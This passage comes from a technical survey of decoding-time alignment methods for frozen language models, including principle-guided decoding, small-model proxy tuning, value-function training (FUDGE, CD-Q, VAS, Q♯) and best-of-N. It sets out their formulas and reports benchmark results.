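Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$. Stopping the sum after any prefix gives the log ratio for that prefix. At the optimum, the tuned model's probability for a prefix is $\pi_U$'s probability for it, times the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over $\pi_U$'s possible completions, divided by $Z$. The log ratio is therefore the prefix's soft value minus the soft value of the empty answer. Training only comes near the optimum, so in practice the score is an estimate. The score also depends on how $\pi_U$ would continue the prefix, and a larger model might continue it differently.

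### OPAD: one model with and without a principle

The cheapest pair is a single frozen model that runs twice, once with a written principle in the prompt and once without. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, call their version OPAD. For a principle $c$, the reward at token $t$ covers the last two steps:

$$r_t = \sum_{s=t-1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_0(y_s \mid x, c, y_{<s})}{\pi_0(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}$$

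The program then draws the next token from

$$p(y_t) \propto \pi_0(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda r_t}$$

The starting point is the model that already has the principle in its prompt, so OPAD exaggerates whatever effect the principle has by itself. Suppose the principle asks for a formal tone and only two words can come next. With $\lambda = 1$, and looking at the current step alone, the calculation is:

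| Next word | Without principle | With principle | Ratio | With principle × ratio | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Hi | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The prompt alone raises the probability of "Dear" but leaves "Hi" more likely. OPAD makes "Dear" more likely than "Hi". The probability of "Dear" would be 0.62 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.96 at $\lambda = 2$.

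Taken literally, the formula gives the same probabilities whether it sums over two steps or one. When the program chooses $y_t$, the previous token is already fixed, so its term is the same for every candidate and cancels in the rescaling. Yet in a test on dialogue prompts with Mistral-7B, the two-step version won 38.3% of comparisons with plain prompting and lost 22.3%, while the one-step version won 30.3% and lost 22.0%. The program used in the test presumably computes the earlier term differently, perhaps separately for every word in the vocabulary. Sums over three or four steps did no better than sums over two.

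OPAD assumes that the model already knows enough to answer and that prompting it with the principle makes it follow the principle only partly. Zhu and colleagues say that a model without the knowledge needs training. They also argue that pushing the prompted model away from the unprompted one brings it closer to the text people want, provided that the unprompted model matches that text poorly and the principle matches it well. Their proof is a verbal argument. Many policies are far from the unprompted model and no better, so the method depends on the principle moving the model toward the text people want.

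The main experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models and 400 prompts per dataset. GPT-4 Turbo compared OPAD's answers with those of other methods. Each cell below gives OPAD's share of wins minus its share of losses, in percentage points. Many comparisons ended in ties.

| OPAD against | Summaries, Vicuna | Summaries, Mistral | Dialogue, Vicuna | Dialogue, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle in the prompt | +8.5 | +7.8 | +12.3 | +16.0 |
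| Best-of-16 | +1.5 | −7.0 | −11.0 | +3.7 |
| PPO | +13.6 | +13.0 | −6.5 | +6.0 |
| DPO | +20.7 | +15.5 | +0.2 | +5.2 |

With 400 prompts, a gap of less than about eight points could be chance. By that standard, OPAD improved on plain prompting, though one of the four gaps is borderline. It beat both kinds of retraining on summaries but not in dialogue, even though the judge's instructions for dialogue repeat OPAD's principle almost point by point. Best-of-16 did at least as well as OPAD overall, but it needs 16 answers and a reward model, which had been trained on data from the same two tasks. OPAD needs two passes through the model per token, which roughly doubled the time per token from 0.037 to 0.073 seconds.

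The gains were larger when the principle was to play a role, such as a poet or a talk show host. With Vicuna-7B, OPAD won 56.0% of comparisons with plain prompting and lost 7.5%. The margin was narrower with Vicuna-33B (39.5% to 12.5%), which already follows instructions better. On general dialogue with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained with RLHF, the margin was only three points (19.5% to 16.5%). Current models follow instructions better than any of these, so OPAD would probably improve them less.

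Raising the guidance strength $\lambda$ did not help either. On the role-playing prompts, OPAD won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3% at $\lambda = 0.5$, but won 39.0% and lost 48.8% at $\lambda = 2$. Zhu and colleagues also warn that strict adherence to a principle can make the text formulaic.

### Contrasting a good prompt with a bad one

The second prompt can be neutral, or it can discourage the quality that the first encourages. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) do the latter in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, contrasting an "expert" prompt with an "adversarial" one. They first sample answers, score them with a reward model, and show the language model the best or worst ones as examples to get even better or worse ones. GPT-4 then turns the best and worst answers into the two prompts.

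The next-token probabilities are proportional only to the ratio of a token's probability under the expert prompt to its probability under the adversarial one, which overrates rare tokens. A token with probabilities of 0.001 under the expert prompt and 0.00001 under the adversarial one has a ratio of 100, while a sensible token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has a ratio of only 3. The program therefore excludes every token whose probability under the expert prompt is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

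On dialogue prompts, this raised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards from 0.45 to 0.78 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, while retraining with PPO reached 0.72. But for Llama-2-7B, the average rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, while PPO reached 2.73. Unlike OPAD, the method also needs a reward model for each quality.

### A small pair steering a large model

Prompts can only draw out behavior that a model already partly shows. Fine-tuning can teach more, and a small model is much cheaper to tune than a large one. Mitchell and colleagues apply the difference that tuning makes in a small model to a large frozen one:

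$$p(y_t) \propto \pi_0(y_t) \left(\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_U(y_t)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Now $\pi_0$ is the large model, $\pi_T$ and $\pi_U$ are the small tuned and untuned models, and all three receive the same prompt and prefix. Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning and set $\lambda$ to 1. In one of their examples, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with the wrong place. The large untuned model gives high probability to the right place, but also to his year of birth, which the user didn't ask for. The ratio of the small models' probabilities favors places over years, and the large model's probabilities then determine which place is chosen.

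Using GPT-4 as the judge, Mitchell and colleagues found that a larger frozen model mainly improved factual accuracy, while a larger tuned pair mainly improved helpfulness. Combining a large frozen model with a small pair achieved nearly 70% of the accuracy gain from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and compared it with direct retraining. They steered the untuned Llama-2 70B with pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The pair included a general chat model for the first three tests below and a Python model for the last.

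| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned, alone | 70B steered by the 7B pair | 70B retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate (%) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Misleading questions, truthful and informative (%) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| School math problems, correct (%) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Python functions, solved in ten tries (%) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

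Steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and the retrained model across five measures of chat behavior, though results varied by task. The steered model did better than the retrained one on misleading questions but closed only about half the gap in math. In the Python test, steering closed about a third of the gap, and the steered large model did little better than the small tuned model alone. On a second set of programming problems, the steered 70B model did worse than the small tuned one (50.6% compared with 53.6%).

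The pair can also include the large model itself, if someone has already tuned it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to change the strength of a model's alignment afterwards. From the formula for $\pi^*$, they prove that the best policies for all values of $\lambda$ are mixtures of the untuned model and any one of the tuned ones. In practice they mix the two models' logits $h$, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, at each token:

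$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\alpha\, h_T + (1 - \alpha)\, h_U\big]$$

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the untuned model, 1 gives the tuned one, and a value above 1 amplifies the change made by tuning. OPAD at $\lambda = 1$ is the same mixture at $\alpha = 2$, with the prompted model in place of the tuned one. When a user asked a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at $\alpha = 0$ and a warning at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 10$ the warning began to lose coherence. Running both models doubles the time and memory, so Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find a good strength and then retraining once at that setting.

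### Weak-to-strong search

Multiplying probabilities token by token works only if the models divide text into the same tokens. If the large model treats "unhappy" as one token and the small models split it into "un" and "happy", the small models have no single probability for the whole word. The method also needs the large model's probability for every candidate token. When Liu, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial answer, so they could test only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. On these, a pair of small models with knowledge of recent news raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

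Models with different vocabularies can sometimes be combined. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a method that combines models over bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. The paper used a tuned and an untuned 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to steer Llama-3.1-8B, and the combination consistently did better than either the untuned Llama or the small tuned model. The method still uses the large model's probabilities.

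*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) avoids both requirements. It lets the large model write ordinary text and uses the small pair only to choose among the results. The search has three settings: the number of drafts to keep ($W$), the number of continuations per draft ($K$) and the length of each continuation in tokens ($L$).

1. The large model continues each of the $W$ drafts in $K$ different ways, adding $L$ tokens each time.
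2. The small tuned and untuned models each compute the log probability of all $W \times K$ texts, from the beginning of the answer. The score is the difference.
3. The program keeps the $W$ texts with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It repeats these steps until all the drafts it has kept are complete, then outputs the one with the highest score.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt for a movie review and a pair of small models tuned to favor positive ones. With $W = K = 2$, the large model produces four continuations. "Like the fun story" scores 5.1, "liked the nice play" 4.7, "hate the boring plot" 0.8 and "found it too long" 0.4. The search keeps the first two, and the large model continues from them.

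The large model passes only text to the small models, which split it into their own tokens. The formula has no $\lambda$. Instead, the large model's samples limit how far the answer can move from that model's usual output, and more samples or shorter segments allow it to move further. If $W$ is 1 and each continuation is a complete answer, the search becomes best-of-N with the log ratio as the score.

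Keeping several drafts helped in a summarization test in which two 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models steered Llama-2-7B. The average reward was 0.65 without steering. With 16 continuations at each step, the search raised it to 1.35 when it kept one draft and 1.65 when it kept eight. For writing positive movie reviews, the token-by-token formula did better than the search when all the models shared a vocabulary, possibly because changing a few words is enough to make a review positive.

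For general instructions, Zhou and colleagues steered other models with a tuned and an untuned 7-billion-parameter model downloaded from the internet. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against its own, with win rates corrected for length. The tuned small model won only about 10% of these comparisons, yet steering with the pair raised the win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9%. It also raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 16.0% to 20.1%, without using GPT-3.5's probabilities. These gains are modest, and the win rate measures preference. Zhou and colleagues left open whether the method works for tasks with a correct answer.

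A log ratio may have better uses than scoring whole segments. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* that the ratio worked better for adjusting single tokens, while a separately trained value function worked better for choosing between segments.

### What the ratio misses

A log ratio measures how much a principle or a round of tuning changed the probabilities. If the principle makes no difference to a word, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and guidance has no effect at any strength. A misunderstood principle is worse. If the model in the earlier example had read "formal" as "long-winded", OPAD would have raised the wrong word's probability from 0.4 to 0.8. With Pythia-2.8B on the role-playing prompts, OPAD did no better than the same model without any principle, winning 26.3% of comparisons and losing 30.8%. Zhu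 and colleagues explain that small models often lack the ability or knowledge to respond properly. But size isn't the only factor, since OPAD won 70.8% and lost 9.8% with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is even smaller but had been through RLHF.

When a small pair lacks a fact, the large model can supply it, as in the Yo-Yo Ma example. But tuning a large model can bring out skills that the same tuning doesn't produce in a small one, and the small pair's ratio doesn't reflect those skills. That may explain much of the shortfall in math and programming.

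Ratios for rare words are unreliable as well, because they divide one tiny, poorly estimated probability by another. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the adjustment for tokens to which the small tuned model assigned very low probability. Factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt with a mild filter but rose to 0.352 with a stricter one.

A weak guide can also make a model worse. In Gan, Li and Luo (2026), *To Intervene or Not*, a small aligned model suggested the next token whenever the larger model was unsure. Results ranged from large gains to large losses across nine models and six benchmarks. On three benchmarks, combinations with more frequent suggestions did significantly worse. Gan and colleagues explain that the small model often errs at the same difficult points as the large one, and that a bad suggestion leads to more uncertainty and more suggestions. Limiting suggestions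 to 15% of tokens lowered the scores of the difficult combinations further, because it also removed good suggestions. The experiments used suggested tokens rather than log ratios, but a ratio from a model that errs at the same points would have the same weakness.

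## Learning to score unfinished answers

Developers can score prefixes with a log ratio only if they have a suitable pair of models or a principle that the frozen model can follow. Many instead have a reward model, which scores finished answers. They can apply it to prefixes anyway or train another network to predict the finished answer's reward from a prefix, and both options leave the steered model frozen.

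### Why a reward model misjudges prefixes

ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024, applies the reward model directly. Each candidate for the next token gets the score

$$\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(x, y_{\le t})$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the answer up to and including the candidate. The program takes the candidate with the highest score, or samples according to the scores. The reward model $r$ has only ever trained on finished answers.

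Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that this training leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined. They write the reward of a finished answer as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The Bradley–Terry formula compares only the totals of two answers, so training fixes the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. A total of 0.9 over three tokens could be 0.3 each, or 5, −5 and 0.9, or 0, 0 and 0.9. In the last case, every prefix scores zero and the steering factors cancel. The program then uses the frozen model's probabilities for every token before the last, whereas RLHF generally changes the probabilities at every position.

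The proof concerns what the training data determine. A real reward model is a network that scores any text, and its score for half an answer might still be useful. To check, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and cut most of them short. Two people chose the more promising summary of each pair. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% on summaries cut to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. Those last three figures are about chance, though each figure comes from at most ten pairs, because ties were excluded. In the same paper, ARGS raised the average reward of summaries by GPT-2 large from −0.11 to 1.57. Some of that gain may come from ARGS always taking the top candidate, while the unsteered model sampled.

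Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes too. They cut the preferred answer $y^w$ and the rejected answer $y^l$ to the same length $i$ and let the pieces inherit the preference:

$$L_i = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\, y^w_{\le i}) - r(x,\, y^l_{\le i})\right)}}\right]$$

With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that the first answer will be preferred once both are finished. Training requires only an ordinary set of preference pairs and took about two hours on four graphics cards. The average reward of the summaries rose to 2.36. On dialogue, the method scored −0.88 and ARGS scored −0.97, a difference well within the error.

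These scores can be misleading because they are based on completions by whoever wrote the preference data, not by the frozen model. If those writers usually followed a clumsy opening with a good answer and the frozen model usually doesn't, the opening's score will be too high.

### Regression on the final reward

To measure what the frozen model will do with a prefix, the training answers have to come from the frozen model. The simplest method of this kind is FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021 to predict whether a text will have some attribute. Mudgal and colleagues adapted it to rewards. The frozen model writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and a network $V_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ learns to predict that score from every prefix:

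$$L_{\text{FUDGE}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y)\big)^2\right]$$

All prefixes of an answer get the same target, even if the answer began well and went wrong in the last line. Training with squared error still works because it pushes the prediction for a prefix toward the average outcome of the answers that share it. If seven of ten sampled answers with the same prefix earn 1 and three earn 0, the single prediction with the smallest total squared error is the mean, 0.7, which estimates the prefix's value. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a network to predict how much longer an answer will run, and it uses the same property, that the outcome of one sampled answer is an unbiased estimate of the value under a fixed policy. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on $L_{\text{FUDGE}}$ converges to a stationary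 point of the loss that uses the true values as targets.

The drawback is that these targets are noisy. If a prefix has a true value of 0.7, each target is still either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Ten answers rarely share a long prefix, so most prefixes appear only once in the training data and the network has to average over similar ones.

### The Bellman target

Mudgal and colleagues' own method, CD-Q (CD stands for controlled decoding), replaces the noisy target with a prediction. It uses the relation between a prefix's value and the values of the prefixes one token longer, known as the Bellman equation. The target for an unfinished prefix is

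$$v_t = \sum_z \pi_0(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the whole vocabulary. For a finished answer the target is the reward itself. The loss is again half the squared difference between $V_\theta(x, y_{\le t})$ and the target, and training treats the target as a constant when it adjusts the weights.

In the three-token example from the first section, the target for the prefix is 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.30, whichever token the training answer contains. The training can therefore use scored answers from any source, not just the frozen model, as long as the frozen model's token probabilities are available during training.

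Early in training, however, the targets are predictions from an untrained network. Only the predictions for finished answers are trained on real rewards, and accuracy has to spread backward from there, one token at a time. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training deep networks on their own predictions in this way as notoriously unstable.

In Mudgal and colleagues' tests, CD-Q predicted the length of finished answers with much less noise than FUDGE, but the two were equally mediocre at judging helpfulness and harmlessness. On 1,500 test pairs of finished answers, the reward model picked the preferred answer 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and FUDGE 62.9%. CD-Q and FUDGE had both learned from that reward model's scores, but kept less than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data caused the loss.

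### Value augmented sampling

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, combine the two kinds of target. Their method, VAS, trains on the frozen model's own answers with an algorithm called TD(λ). Its λ has nothing to do with guidance strength, so the mixing number is $m$ here. The target for a prefix is

$$G_t = (1 - m)\, V_\theta(x, y_{\le t+1}) + m\, G_{t+1}$$

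and at the end of the answer it is the reward. The loss is the squared difference between $V_\theta(x, y_{\le t})$ and $G_t$. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 and 0.8 for the next two prefixes, after which the answer ends with a reward of 1. With $m = 0.5$, the target for the second of these prefixes is 1, for the first it is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and for the current prefix 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. Setting $m = 1$ gives a target of 1, as in FUDGE. Setting $m = 0$ gives 0.5, the prediction for the next prefix alone.

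A value of $m$ between 0 and 1 makes the targets less noisy than FUDGE's, but also introduces some of the network's own errors into them. This improved results in a test on chat answers, where GPT-4 preferred VAS to the version with $m = 1$ in 65% of comparisons. VAS also did slightly better than choosing the best of 128 complete answers, winning 54% of comparisons.

Han and colleagues directly tested whether a more accurate value function steers the model better. They had the frozen model write ten completions for each of a set of held-out prefixes, and used the average reward of each prefix's completions as its reference value.

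| Training examples | Mean squared error of the value | Average reward when steering |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

More data reduced the error and raised the reward, although three points are too few to establish how closely error and reward are linked. A larger value model also helped. Answers steered by a 7-billion-parameter value model won about 80% of comparisons with the unsteered Llama-2 7B, and those steered by a 1-billion-parameter model won 68%.

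VAS needs only text and scores for training, so it can steer a commercial model. Han and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 requests for a home-search tool and used success or failure as the reward. With one example in the prompt, steering raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5%. Steering required the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which OpenAI's service supplied for that model.

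A drawback of VAS is the computation scoring requires. Mudgal and colleagues' network returns values for all possible next tokens in one pass. Han and colleagues tried to train such a network but had difficulty with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Their VAS network scores one prefix at a time, so 20 candidates require 20 evaluations.

### The average and the exponential value

FUDGE, CD-Q and VAS all estimate the average future reward. The whole-answer target $\pi^*$ calls for a different quantity, which the first section introduced as the soft value:

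$$V_{\text{soft}}(x, y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{\lambda r(x, y)} \mid x, y_{\le t}\right]$$

The probability of a prefix under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the frozen model $\pi_0$, multiplied by $e^{\lambda V_{\text{soft}}}$ and divided by $Z$. The probability that the next token is $z$ is the probability of the prefix with $z$ added, divided by the probability of the prefix without it. The divisor is the same for every $z$, so the next-token probability is proportional to $\pi_0(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\, e^{\lambda V_{\text{soft}}(x, y_{\le t}, z)}$.

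In the first section's example with $\lambda = 2$, a prefix that always earns 0.5 and one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability have the same average reward, but the second has a higher soft value of 0.72. If two equally likely tokens lead to these prefixes, steering by average reward leaves each token at 50%, while steering by soft values gives the token leading to the uncertain prefix its correct probability of 61%.

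The uncertain token is worth more because the program will steer the later tokens too. The average is calculated as if the frozen model finished the answer unaided, with a 50% chance of ending with a reward of 1. Under the optimal policy at $\lambda = 2$, that chance is 88%. When guidance is weak, the soft value is roughly the average plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance of the reward, so the two differ little. The difference grows with $\lambda$ and with uncertainty about the outcome.

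Zhou and colleagues object that CD and VAS therefore don't optimize the objective they start from. The objection applies to the whole-answer objective, but not to Mudgal and colleagues' own token-level objective, for which the CD policy is optimal. One fix is to regress on $e^{\lambda r}$ instead of $r$. With $\lambda = 10$ and rewards from 0 to 1, those targets range from 1 to about 22,000, so a few high-reward answers would dominate the training.

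Q♯, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, learns the distribution of the final reward. If the reward is 0 or 1, the network predicts the probability $p$ of a 1, with the usual loss for a yes-or-no outcome:

$$L = -r \log p - (1 - r) \log(1 - p)$$

When the reward $r$ is either 0 or 1, the network predicts the probability $p$ that it is 1, and the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ is $1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}$. For other rewards, the network predicts the probability that the reward falls in each of a series of intervals. The same network works at any guidance strength $\lambda$ because $\lambda$ is used only after training.

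When the reward is 0 or 1, the average is $p$, so a developer can apply the formula to the output of an existing FUDGE or VAS value function without training anything. The conversion keeps the candidates in the same order and changes only how much more weight the program gives one than another. With graded rewards, the average isn't enough to compute the formula, and ranking candidates by it can even put them in the wrong order.

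On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Q♯ reached higher accuracy than CD and VAS with a smaller KL divergence from the frozen model. But Q♯ also uses a different loss and different training data, so the soft value may not be the only reason it did better. On a simpler task, finding a path through a small graph, CD did about as well as Q♯.

### Training on steered answers

A value function that has learned only from the frozen model's answers faces unfamiliar text once it starts to steer. The better it steers, the further the text moves from its training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, address this with iterative value refinement:

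1. The frozen model writes four answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The value function trains on all their prefixes, with the same squared loss as FUDGE.
3. The value function steers the frozen model with $\lambda = 2$ to produce new answers, which the reward model scores.
4. The value function trains again on the new answers.

Liu and colleagues first presented the method in 2025 and published it in 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing. In the test below, each value function chose among short continuations written by a Llama model, which had 3 billion parameters for summaries and 8 billion for dialogue. The figures are average rewards, and unsteered summaries averaged 3.2.

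| Value function | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Refinement, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round accounts for most of the improvement on dialogue but adds only 0.05 on summaries. A third round added just 0.05 on dialogue. The first round has the same loss as FUDGE, so its lead over FUDGE probably comes from the extra answers per prompt. The same reward model supplied both the training targets and these scores, which favors methods that fit it closely. But refinement also did best when GPT-4 judged the dialogue answers. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred the steered answers to unsteered ones 77.5% of the time with refinement, 68.5% with VAS and 64.9% with FUDGE. They estimate that refinement used eight times as much training computation as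 either of the other methods.

Refinement also changes what the value function estimates. In the second round, the steered policy finishes the answers, so the targets no longer describe the frozen model. Liu and colleagues define the ideal value as the average reward under the optimal policy. For the prefix that leads to 0 or 1 with equal odds, that average is 0.88, while the plain average is 0.5 and the soft value is 0.72. The soft value is lower than 0.88 because it subtracts the KL divergence needed to reach the good outcome (0.33 nats, divided by $\lambda = 2$). Repeated rounds can therefore raise the estimate above the soft value, which is what the whole-answer target requires.

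Q♯ avoids this by splitting each training answer at a random point. The steered policy generates the first part and the frozen model generates the rest. Training then covers the prefixes that steering produces, while the rewards still come from the frozen model's completions.

A third approach keeps every value function it trains. In *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), each round trains a new function by regression on answers steered by the previous ones, and all of them together steer the final model. Each new function estimates values under the same policy it then improves, and Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal policy under standard assumptions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against GPT-4 rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, but every round adds another network to run while the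 model writes.

### One target for the whole answer

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, criticize regression on the final reward for forcing every prefix toward the same number. Their aggregate value-matching loss requires only that the predictions for an answer of $T$ tokens average out to its reward:

$$L_{\text{per-token}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y)\big)^2\right]$$

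$$L_{\text{aggregate}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y)\right)^2\right]$$

For an answer with a reward of 0.6, predictions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have a per-token loss of 0.05 and an aggregate loss of zero.

Hu and colleagues compared value functions trained with both losses against ARGS and Transfer Q*, a 2024 method that Huang co-developed, which looks several tokens ahead before scoring a candidate. They used 100 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval, and steered every token. A separate reward model scored the answers, with higher scores being better.

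| Steered model and test | Unsteered | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value function, per-token loss | Value function, aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |

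On general instructions, ARGS and Transfer Q* made both models worse than no steering, while the trained value functions improved them. With Qwen, ARGS scored more than 11 points below the unsteered model, a drop consistent with Rashid and colleagues' argument. But the methods used different reward models. The value functions learned from one with 8 billion parameters, while ARGS and Transfer Q* used versions matched to the small steered models. The reward model used to score the results belongs to the same Skywork family as all of these.

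The aggregate loss beats the per-token loss by a smaller margin, but it does so in all four rows. Hu and colleagues' explanation for this is only partly right. When the answers come from the frozen model, a shared target is noisy but correct on average. But Hu and colleagues trained on answers from existing datasets, in one case written by 17 different language models, so per-token regression estimated how those models would finish each prefix.

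A more basic problem is that minimizing the aggregate loss can give the wrong values. Suppose every answer has two tokens, the first is always the same, and the second decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, with equal odds. The true values are 0.5 after the first token and then 1 or 0, and per-token regression finds them. The aggregate loss is zero for predictions of 0.5 followed by 1.5 or −0.5, and also for 0 followed by 2 or 0. As with a reward model for finished answers, training determines only the sum of the predictions, not how it is divided between the tokens. In every solution, the predictions for the two possible second tokens differ by 2 instead of 1, which has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. Stronger guidance may therefore explain some of the gain, and a comparison at equal KL divergence would separate that part from the rest.

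Hu and colleagues' tests suggest that guidance strength isn't the whole explanation. With the per-token loss, the predictions varied over the first few tokens and then became nearly constant. The predictions varied more with the aggregate loss. To check whether this variation was meaningful, they inserted the words "Banana elephant purple" into answers and compared the scores there with those of the other tokens. For Qwen on ordinary chat, the nonsense words halfway through an answer scored 4.8 standard deviations lower than the other tokens with the aggregate loss and 1.3 lower with the per-token loss. At the very beginning of an answer, the difference was larger with the per-token loss (5.2 compared with 2.1).

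A score does well on this test if it dips at the bad words and then recovers. If the nonsense has spoiled the answer, a true value function should stay low afterwards, so it would do poorly. The aggregate loss may produce a useful signal for choosing the next token without strictly estimating the value.

### Changing the frozen model

A value function is by definition specific to one frozen model, because it predicts how that model will finish the text. Rashid and colleagues see this as a drawback of controlled decoding, because switching to a new model means generating new answers and training again. They train their own prefix scorer on preference data alone, so it isn't tied to a particular model.

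In practice, value functions have transferred well between related models. Mudgal and colleagues moved theirs from the smallest PaLM 2 model to two larger ones, and it performed about as well as best-of-N on both. Liu and colleagues trained a value function on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and used it with Llama models of three sizes.

| Steered model | Unsteered reward | Steered reward | Gain |
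|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | −7.71 | 3.78 | 11.49 |
| Llama 3B (source of the training answers) | 1.56 | 13.34 | 11.78 |
| Llama 8B | 7.67 | 20.42 | 12.75 |

The largest gain was on a model the value function had not been trained on. Hu and colleagues likewise used one value function for both the base and chat versions of a model. They also used a 4-billion-parameter value model to steer Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

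Steering depends only on the differences between candidates' values, which helps to explain these results. A half-finished calculation may be worth 0.7 with one model and 0.9 with a better one, but if the alternatives rise by the same amount, the steered probabilities don't change. The value function needs retraining when a new model changes those differences. For example, a weak model may do best to avoid a long derivation that a strong model would complete correctly. The old value function would keep steering the strong model away from it.

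All these transfers stayed within one family of models, so they are weak evidence about a switch to an unrelated one. A developer can test the old value function first by having the new model complete a few hundred prefixes several times each and comparing the average reward for each prefix with the prediction. A new reward requires training a new value function unless it is a weighted sum of rewards that already have value functions.

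## Using the score while the model writes

A program can apply a score to finished answers, to short continuations or to every next token. This choice determines how much text the frozen model writes, how often the scorer runs and how long the user waits for the first word. The comparison that follows assumes an answer of 500 tokens, with eight candidates each time the program selects one.

### Best-of-N

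In best-of-N, the frozen model writes N complete answers, a reward model or judge scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. With eight candidates averaging 500 tokens each, the model writes 4,000 tokens and the scorer runs eight times. The method needs neither token probabilities nor a value function, since it scores only finished answers. The model can write all eight in parallel, but the user sees nothing until they are finished.

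Success depends on coverage. If the frozen model gives good answers a total probability of $p$, the chance that at least one of N candidates is good is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If each candidate independently has probability $p = 0.2$ of being good, eight candidates have an 83% chance of including at least one good answer, and reaching 99% takes 21. If $p = 0.01$, eight candidates have only an 8% chance, and reaching 99% takes 459. The score must still rank a good answer highest, and with very many candidates, errors in the score can make the result worse.

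Best-of-N has no guidance strength $\lambda$, so N sets how far the output moves from the frozen model. Mudgal and colleagues use this upper limit on the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

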